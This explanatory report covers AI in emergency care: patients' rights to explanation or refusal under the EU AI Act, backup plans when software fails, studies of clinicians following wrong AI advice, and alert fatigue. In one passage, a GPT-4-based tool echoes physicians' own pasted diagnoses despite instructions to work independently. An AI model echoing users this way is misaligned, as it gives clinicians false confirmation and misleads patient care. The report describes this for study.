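The EU's AI Act does not let patients refuse an algorithm, but it lets some of them ask what the algorithm did. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital using the system, rather than its maker, must provide the explanation.

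The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a triage level that a nurse confirmed. *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* notes that the Court of Justice, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, held that the GDPR gives people a right to know the logic behind an automated decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, explains that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation. Patients whose triage involved a nurse are therefore the most likely to need it.

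It is not fully settled which emergency tools count. The European Commission's *Essential Services* confirms that software that only ranks patients is an Annex III system, but triage software that is also a medical device is harder to classify. The draft guidelines quoted in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) put such a tool under the rules for regulated products if it needs outside assessment. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both those rules and Annex III. If Annex III did not apply, a patient could, oddly, demand an explanation about a simple queue-sorting program but not about one that also gives clinical advice.

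Patients may also have to wait for an explanation until December 2027, when the duties for emergency triage systems start. Even then, it will usually arrive too late to change the care they get that day, so its main use is in a complaint. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization, argues that explanations must contain enough for people to challenge a decision. To do that, a triage patient would need to know not only that the hospital uses AI, but also what triage level it suggested, the main facts behind that suggestion, and whether the nurse changed the level.

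A broader right would add to clinicians' work. Quebec's Law 5 gives patients an explanation of decisions based exclusively on automated processing, and *The Right to Explanation in AI* considers how courts might interpret that phrase. Physicians' existing duty to inform patients would barely change under a narrow interpretation, but they might have to explain every decision made with the help of an automated system under a broad one.

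### A patient with chest pain who refuses

Suppose a 58-year-old man with chest pain agrees to an ECG but doesn't want AI to read it. He is alert and understands the question. US guidelines call for a clinician to review an ECG within 10 minutes of arrival, so a physician should be reading it anyway. Staff can also repeat the ECG and take blood tests for heart damage.

A hospital can let a patient refuse software analysis of his ECG because the trace concerns only him and a physician can interpret it. The hospital needs a way to keep the trace out of the software, which may be difficult if the machine sends every trace automatically. If the software has already run, hiding its output would still let the physician read the trace independently, but the patient's data would already have been used.

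He also needs to know how refusing might harm him. Suppose 5% of patients like him have a blocked artery, and physicians recognize 80% of those blockages on the first ECG with the software but 70% without it. Refusing would then raise his chance of having a blockage that is initially missed by half a percentage point, or one in 200. Later tests might find it, but the delay could damage his heart. A physician could explain this in under a minute if the hospital had already measured the difference.

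In the United States, EMTALA guarantees an emergency patient an examination, but it is doubtful whether the patient can insist on an ECG without AI. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not help if a physician actually makes the diagnosis. The patient might be able to ask for an explanation if the software counts as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft treats ECGs as biometric data and classifies software that infers health status from such data as high-risk. The draft's example concerns a person's gait and the stage of a disease, so it is uncertain whether software that reads ECGs for heart attacks would count.

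### An unconscious patient

An unconscious woman arrives alone after a fall, and software can mark a possible bleed on her head CT. She cannot consent, and waiting could kill her, so the emergency exception to consent covers the scan and the treatment. It should presumably also cover software that helps staff read the scan, although HB5115 contained no emergency exception.

The exception ends when its conditions no longer hold. If she wakes and understands what has happened, staff have to ask her about further treatment. If her husband arrives first, he can usually decide for her. In Illinois, the Health Care Surrogate Act gives a spouse priority unless the patient has a court-appointed guardian, though an agent she has named would normally decide instead. A surrogate should follow what the patient would have wanted, which may be hard to work out for a tool she had never heard of.

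The other meanings of an alternative still matter for her. She cannot ask for a review, so the hospital has to arrange one itself, for instance by having a radiologist read every head CT regardless of how the software marked it. The hospital also has to apply the GDPR's safeguards without a request, because a patient who cannot speak cannot use her right to contest a decision. A confused patient is in a similar position, but she may understand a simple question at one moment and not the next. Staff should judge whether she can make this particular choice rather than assume that her confusion prevents her from making any.

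### A patient in a queue that software has sorted

A man with stomach pain is the third of six people waiting for a bed. One bed is free now, and another will come free every 20 minutes. The nurses would put all six at level 3 and take them in order of arrival, so he would wait 40 minutes. The software moves the fourth and sixth arrivals up to level 2, so he drops to fifth and waits 80 minutes.

He learns about the software and asks a nurse to triage him without it.

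| How the hospital assigns levels | His level | His wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses triage everyone | 3 | 40 minutes |
| Software triages everyone | 3 | 80 minutes |
| Software triages the others, and a nurse triages him | 3 | 80 minutes |
| Software triages the others, and a nurse moves him up | 2 | None |

His refusal keeps the software out of the decision about his own level, but the software can still affect his wait, which also depends on everyone else's levels. To restore his 40 minutes, the hospital would have to ignore the software's results for two people who did not object and who may be sicker than he is. The software could also have shortened his wait. If it had moved the first arrival down to level 4, he would have gained a place.

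A separate line for people who refuse would not solve this, because somebody must still decide which line gets the next bed. If beds alternated between the lines, the patient who refused would be seen first or second simply for refusing, and other patients would soon learn to refuse too.

A patient can reasonably ask for a review. A nurse can reassess him without looking at the algorithm's suggested triage level, and the nurse in charge can check whether the queue order still makes sense. This is worth doing for people who have waited a long time, even if they don't ask. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an EMTALA verdict for the family of a woman with chest pain whom the hospital had left waiting for about two hours. The court held that an extreme and unjustified delay can amount to a denial of screening.

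The hospital could also give him only a partial explanation. It could tell him how it set his level and that others had gone ahead because they seemed more urgent, but not why the software had moved those two people up, because their medical details are private.

### What patients want, and whether to ask them

Surveys suggest that a large minority of people, and perhaps a majority, would have reservations about AI in their care. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022 and found that 60% would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. People divide more evenly when they have to choose. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and colleagues asked Americans to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic in a hypothetical case, and 53% chose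 the specialist. More people chose the AI clinic when their physician told them it was more accurate. Whether the suspected illness was leukemia or sleep apnea made no significant difference.

Neither study involved emergency patients, and public opinion may have changed since. Someone in severe pain might care more about speed than a person filling in a survey at home. The second study suggests that many people's preferences depend on what they learn about accuracy, so their answers to a bare question such as "Do you mind if we use AI?" would be a poor guide to what they want.

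Some patients have good reasons to refuse. A woman with a psychiatric history might know that language models can rank her as less urgent because of it, as the UT Southwestern study found. Refusing might not help her, since nurses can be biased too, but she is entitled to care about who or what judges her. Telling patients about the software also protects their trust, because those who discover it by accident may wonder what else staff haven't told them.

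Asking every patient, even briefly, could take hours of staff time a day, as with the sepsis monitor, and some of that time would be taken from people who need treatment. A patient who refuses a better tool on a vague suspicion could be badly hurt. Van Kolfschooten doubts that consent to data processing protects patients much in practice, because they depend on the people asking, receive more information than they can absorb, and often have no other way to get care. A consent form signed in those conditions would mainly protect the hospital.

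These drawbacks are a reason not to require prior consent for every tool, but a much weaker reason not to tell patients about the software. A notice at registration and a sentence from the nurse take a few seconds. The hospital could then honor a refusal wherever a clinician can do the same task, as with the man's ECG, and offer an independent reassessment where the software's effect is shared. If a patient is unconscious, staff could explain afterward, as Texas allows.

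### When the software stops working

A hospital also needs a way to work without the algorithm because software fails. If staff can manage during an outage, they can probably manage for one patient who refuses the algorithm. But staff who can triage one patient by hand may not be able to triage a full waiting room that way, which is much harder.

Most research on such failures concerns whole record systems. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety reports connected with outages. In nearly half, there were no backup procedures or staff had not followed them. The most common problems involved laboratory orders and results. Safety reports over-represent outages that went badly, so this does not mean that half of all backup plans fail, but it does show that a written plan is not enough.

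A large failure at one hospital can affect others nearby. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023), Dameff, Tully and colleagues studied two San Diego departments after a 2021 attack on a neighboring health system. The attack did not hit the two departments' computers, but patients and ambulances came to them instead, and the median time in their waiting rooms rose from 21 to 31 minutes. When a hospital's systems are down, patients who want "another method" may in practice have to go to another hospital.

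Losing a single algorithm should be easier to handle, though this depends on the tool. Nurses can apply the Emergency Severity Index on paper. When the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, clinicians still had the vital signs and laboratory results that the alerts used. But nobody can recalculate every patient's sepsis risk by hand all night, so the practical replacement is more frequent checks by nurses, who may already be short of time. At a hospital with no radiologist on site overnight, a remote radiologist who needs a working network connection may have to replace software that marks bleeds.

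Staff also have to stay able to triage patients without the algorithm. Van Kolfschooten warns that clinicians who rely heavily on AI may lose the expertise they need to intervene. A few patient refusals a month would give them little practice. Regular shifts without the triage software would give them more, and the hospital could compare the triage levels assigned on those shifts with those from ordinary shifts to check whether its alternative still works. The practice shifts should include some at night, when fewer experienced colleagues are there to help.

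## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Hospitals rely on clinicians to notice when software is wrong. In experiments, clinicians often miss the errors, though the rate depends on the task, the clinician's experience and how researchers count misses. In one 2026 study, physicians who had already chosen the right answer abandoned it in 17 of the 48 cases where a language model wrongly disagreed with them. Researchers have seldom tested emergency staff in this way.

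### Errors of commission and omission

A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the software did not flag. For example, if the software marks a bleed that isn't there on the head CT of the confused 71-year-old woman, a physician who stops her blood thinner because of the mark makes an error of commission. If she does have a bleed, but the software doesn't mark it and the radiologist misses it, the radiologist makes an error of omission.

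A radiologist can check a wrong mark, but has no prompt to look where the algorithm has missed something. Radiologists who have come to expect marks may also search the unmarked parts of a scan less carefully.

Acting on wrong advice is an old problem with ECG software. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

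### How experiments isolate the effect

A physician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To tell whether the advice caused the mistake, researchers need results for the same cases with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice.

For example, physicians might diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. A study that did not test physicians alone would report only the 35-point gap between correct and wrong advice, which also includes the 15-point benefit of correct advice.

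Researchers can randomly assign clinicians to different conditions, or ask each clinician to answer alone and then again after seeing the advice. The second design shows which answers changed, but some people change their minds on a second look even without advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what participants achieved without help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite a 2017 meta-analysis covering tasks such as ECG interpretation and drug administration, in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%. The increase is relative, so clinicians who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without support would make about 25 with faulty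 support.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it had. A mistaken colleague might therefore mislead a physician as badly as faulty software does, but the software can give the same advice in hundreds of departments.

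### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known experiment on wrong advice comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it in detail. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

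| Readers | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that checked its staff only on such cases would not have seen the difference.

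The drops are too large to use as estimates for routine work. The experiment had no condition without advice, so the drops combine the loss of correct advice with the harm done by wrong advice. The AI was fake, it was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in practice. But the high error rate could also have made the readers more suspicious than usual, since someone who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row has less reason to doubt the next one.

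A smaller breast-screening study tested errors of omission, in which readers miss a cancer that the AI did not flag. According to Sánchez, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had chosen an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong, so this is only an early sign that a missing prompt can mislead readers. If the effect is real, how much it matters depends on how often the software fails to flag something it should.

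As a rough illustration, suppose that for 100 patients with a dangerous illness, a missing alert lowers clinicians' sensitivity by 32 points, as in the eye-tracking study, and an alert raises it by 10 points.

| | Tool that flags 80 of the 100 | Tool that flags 33 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases found because of alerts | 8 | about 3 |
| Extra cases missed because of silence | about 6 | about 21 |
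| Net change in cases found | about +2 | about −18 |

Some deployed tools flag as few cases as the second one. Sánchez cites a validation of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations in which the model's sensitivity was 33%. The 32-point drop may not apply to sepsis, since clinicians have many other reasons to suspect it, but a tool with low sensitivity gives them far more opportunities to be falsely reassured when it raises no alert.

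Clinicians may also search less carefully after getting used to AI prompts. A Polish study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their centers began using it routinely. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez notes that the before-and-after design cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in patients. The study covered only the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

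### A language model that cites its sources

Language models can cite sources for their answers, which should let physicians check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians do this. They built a system, CORA, that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question and displays the passages it relied on.

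Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and judged whether each passage supported the answer.
3. The physician kept the original answer or changed it.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions in which CORA was right from those in which it was wrong:

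| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterward | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The average gain of 11.8 points combines a 16-point gain when CORA was right with an 18-point loss when it was wrong. Wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 harmful changes. The other six must have occurred when CORA agreed with the physician's correct answer, so something else caused them.

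Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance, each limited to decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of decisions in which a physician who was wrong switched to CORA's correct answer. It was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a physician who was right kept that answer when CORA was wrong. It was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

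Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The participants scored between these extremes, so they used some judgment about when to defer.

That judgment depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
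|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but they usually accepted it when a passage seemed to support it. Such a passage might be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

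Trusting a supported answer was generally sensible. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a few wrong answers also look well supported, and physicians have no easy way to recognize them.

The size of the citation effect is uncertain. Only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong answers, and the 34.8% has a 95% confidence interval from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely to see a passage as supportive, in which case their doubt explains part of the change. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations added to the effect of the answers alone. The physicians answered written questions and had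 no patient to examine.

The study also shows why published rates of automation bias vary so much. Physicians gave up 17 correct answers to follow CORA's wrong advice. These were 2% of all decisions, 18% of those in which CORA was wrong, and 35% of those in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. The problem can therefore look minor or serious depending on which decisions are in the denominator. The last rate is the best guide to how well a clinician protects patients from the software's mistakes.

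Explanations have a similar weakness to citations. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. In another 2023 study, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

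Explanations can still help clinicians catch some mistakes. If a triage tool suggests level 2 mainly because of a pulse of 180, and the nurse has just counted 80, the nurse can see from the explanation that the pulse was mistyped. But an explanation can't include information the model never received, such as that the patient is grey and sweating. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and systems that require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer.

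### Experience and time pressure

Emergency clinicians work quickly, so the effect of time pressure matters more for them than for most specialists. Rosbach and colleagues tested this effect with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts did this once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates, working under time pressure on half the images each time.

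The AI improved accuracy overall, but its wrong estimates led the experts to abandon correct judgments at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved their answers further toward the AI's. In an emergency department, a larger error could mean moving a patient down two triage levels instead of one.

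Even without time pressure, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own. Experts relied on it less if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone, and more if they felt more confident while using the AI. Because a clinician's confidence may come from the software, it is a poor sign that the answer is safe.

Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when they had little time and another in which they relied on it less. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarizes an earlier pathology experiment on false confirmation, where the AI repeats a pathologist's own mistake and so entrenches it. Time pressure weakened that effect, possibly because hurried readers have less time to be reassured by the AI's agreement, but it would be unwise to assume that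 time pressure offers any protection in a crowded emergency department.

The usual measures of reliance also miss false confirmation, because they count only cases in which the clinician and the software disagree. If a nurse and a triage model both underrate how urgently an older patient needs care, the nurse doesn't have to change her mind to follow the model, but its agreement may stop her from asking a colleague.

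### Training and displayed uncertainty

The main trial of physicians trained to use language models found that wrong advice still misled them. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

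| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If these scores are averages across all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians' reasoning scores were about 28 points lower on each of those three. Every group received advice, so part of that loss comes from not having correct advice, rather than from being misled by wrong advice.

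As Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial does not show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have lost 20 points instead of 14. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to take the course before or after the test would show whether the course helps.

A later trial tested warnings given to physicians as they made their diagnoses. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light color for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The group that saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

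This is the most promising remedy that researchers have tested against deliberately wrong advice. A busy clinician can see at a glance which recommendation to distrust, without extra reasoning. But the physicians received both warnings together, so we cannot tell from the trial which one helped. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text might make the same mistake and show a green light. The next test should use errors that the model makes on its own.

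Software can also withhold uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. It reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, in which clinicians missed patients who had the condition. That could be a bad tradeoff in emergency care, where a missed stroke usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan. A display that reads "uncertain, assess this patient without the tool" might work better than a blank space, which a clinician could mistake for a normal result.

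### Forming an opinion first

Another common proposal is that clinicians should reach their own conclusion before they see the software's, because a first impression tends to anchor later judgments. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting the AI first with consulting it second, using 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before starting. The others answered with ordinary resources such as PubMed, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could summarize where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

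| Workflow | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. When physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

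These results do not show that seeing the AI first is safer. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so the workflow that gave the AI more influence would tend to score higher. With a less accurate tool, the result might well reverse.

The trial also found an unexpected problem with having physicians answer first. They pasted their initial answers into the system, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to work independently. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. A hospital can prevent the problem by having the model record its answer before it receives the physician's.

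Committing to an answer before seeing the model's does not reliably protect a correct judgment. All of CORA's users answered first, and about a third of those who were right still followed wrong advice. Answering first is still useful because it records what the clinician thought and makes disagreement visible. It is easy to arrange for a physician reading an ECG. A triage nurse could also enter a level before the suggestion appears, which might take only a few seconds because nurses have to enter one anyway.

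### Evidence from emergency departments

Little of this evidence comes from emergency clinicians. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that concern about automation bias in emergency medicine training is based largely on viewpoints and surveys.

The most relevant experiment is in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), which tested 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye on 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a collapsed lung. Each doctor first looked at the plain image, then saw it again with the output of commercial software and said whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, doctors initially answered 339 times that there was no collapsed lung. After the software marked it, they decided to order a CT in 211 of these cases (62.2%).

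The study cannot show how often doctors would follow wrong advice, because the researchers included only images that the software had read correctly. It does show that many emergency doctors will act on a prompt that contradicts their first impression, which helps patients when the prompt is right but could harm them when it is wrong. In the other 128 responses, doctors did not order a CT despite a correct warning.

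The wording of the questions may account for part of the change. About 30% of the responses were inconsistent, as when a doctor reported a collapsed lung and then said that the AI had made a CT unnecessary. Intended CT orders also rose by 5.7 points for patients without a collapsed lung, whose images the software had left unmarked.

Wrong advice about a collapsed lung would also be fairly easy to catch. A doctor who believes a false alarm orders a CT, which shows a normal lung. The patient has had unnecessary radiation and a longer stay, but probably no wrong treatment. When a triage nurse accepts a level that is too low, there is no such test to reveal the mistake, and the patient waits.

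The effects found in dermatology, pathology and breast screening probably run in the same direction in emergency care but differ in size. Emergency department staff could well follow wrong advice more often, because they are often interrupted and have less information with which to challenge the software. Non-specialists and junior trainees are also more likely to agree with wrong AI outputs, and they may be the only doctors available at night.

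Emergency clinicians also have some advantages. In most of these experiments, participants had only text or an image, whereas a nurse can see that a patient with a suggested triage level of 4 is struggling to breathe, and can measure the pulse again. Mistakes in emergency care also have real consequences, which may make staff more careful than volunteers answering questions online.

There seems to be no comparable experiment in which triage nurses received deliberately wrong urgency levels. A hospital could run one safely with recorded or simulated patients. Nurses would assess some patients without the software, some with a correct level and some with a level that was too low. The hospital should count undertriage separately because it is the greater danger. It should also include real cases the model got wrong, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot.

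### Average benefit and harm from wrong advice

In several large trials, AI assistance helped clinicians on average. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, which suggests that radiologists were not missing dangerous tumors because the AI had left them unmarked. In a trial at four stroke centers, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the team shortened the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes.

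Results for open-ended diagnosis are less consistent. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 to half of 50 physicians, some of them in emergency medicine. Sánchez reports that physicians with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians can thus fail to benefit from good advice as well as follow bad advice. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a clear improvement, which they attribute to a system designed for collaboration.

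Sánchez suggests that clinicians benefit most when they can check an output easily. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, though no trial has tested it directly. If it is correct, tools that mark a bleed would help clinicians more than tools that suggest a diagnosis, with triage models somewhere in between.

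The evidence of benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm, partly because researchers design most trials to detect benefit. The studies of wrong advice are small, and many include far more errors than a working system would make. But even a low error rate can affect many patients. A tool that is wrong in 2% of 50,000 visits a year gives wrong advice 1,000 times. If clinicians would have judged half of those cases correctly on their own, but follow the wrong advice in a third of that half, about 167 patients a year get a worse decision because of the tool.

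The benefit outweighs such losses only if the tool is accurate enough in the hospital that uses it. In the CORA study, physicians gained about 16 correct answers per 100 cases when the model was right and lost about 18 per 100 when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the gains and losses would balance at an accuracy of about 53%. At 70% accuracy, physicians would have a net gain of about six correct answers per 100 cases, half their net gain with CORA.

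Like total accuracy, that calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it could favor a tool that prevents many missed sprains but causes a few missed strokes. Chanda and colleagues recommend that studies report results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, and especially where the system is wrong. For an emergency department, those results should also show which illnesses clinicians missed.

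## Why do clinicians ignore alerts?

Clinicians sometimes follow software when it is wrong, but they also often dismiss its warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Alert fatigue explains some of these overrides, but many alerts are wrong or concern a problem the physician is already treating, and dismissing those is reasonable. Sepsis alerts for adults in emergency departments show how hard it is to distinguish alert fatigue from reasonable dismissal.

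### One correct alert in seven

Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 20 of them have sepsis. An alert with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of the 20. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. It therefore fires 114 times and is right about one time in seven.

The hospital can change these numbers by moving the alert's threshold. The figures for the lower and higher thresholds are also invented.

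| | Lower threshold | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 196 | 98 | 39 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 14% | 23% |

Lowering the threshold finds two more patients with sepsis but adds 98 false alerts, or 49 for each extra patient. Raising it avoids 59 false alerts but misses four more patients. The better choice depends on what staff do when the alert fires. If they spend two minutes checking each patient, the 98 extra alerts take a little over three hours. If they start treatment at once, some patients get antibiotics they don't need, and large volumes of fluid can harm a patient on dialysis.

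Dutta and colleagues measured the tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms in the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which they ran at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its alerts to clinicians. At a threshold of 9 on the model's 100-point scale, it flagged 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. More than a fifth of all visits reached that score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, a threshold of 18 flagged 69.4% of sepsis cases, and 19.5% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The second percentage was higher partly because sepsis was over three times as common among admitted patients. No more than half of the flagged visits involved sepsis at any threshold.

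### Overload and learned distrust

One explanation of alert fatigue is that clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort. Another is that they could check alerts but have learned to distrust them because checking is seldom worthwhile. A hospital that cuts the number of alerts reduces the overload but does little to restore trust if the remaining alerts are just as unreliable.

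Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. A clinician who had been accepting 20% of reminders would then accept about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

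The first result supports the overload explanation. The researchers also attribute the effect of repeats to overload, because dismissing each one takes attention. But clinicians also learn from repeats that a reminder probably contains nothing new, so this result fits learned distrust at least as well. Seeing more patients had no effect, which counts against the simplest form of overload, in which busy people run out of time.

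Clinicians may also stop noticing alerts they see often, even useful ones. Ancker and colleagues tested this with six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. But in another study they cite, responses to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the effect may depend on the kind of alert.

These results come from routine primary care and cannot prove causation. Clinicians with sicker patients receive more reminders, for instance, and may have good reasons to put some of them off.

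Interviews provide some support for both explanations. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, intensive care nurses said they responded more slowly to alarms when they were unwell, which suggests overload. But they were describing bedside monitors, and Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that researchers should treat monitor alarms and software alerts separately because the signals and the responses they require differ. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described something closer to distrust, saying that the alerts in the hospital's record system were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them and so felt no fatigue.

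### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

In the example with 114 alerts, a clinician with perfect judgment would dismiss the 98 false ones, an override rate of 86%. An exhausted clinician who dismissed 98 alerts at random would have the same override rate, but would dismiss about 14 of the 16 correct alerts. A hospital that suspects fatigue should therefore check whether staff dismiss a larger share of the correct alerts when the number of alerts rises.

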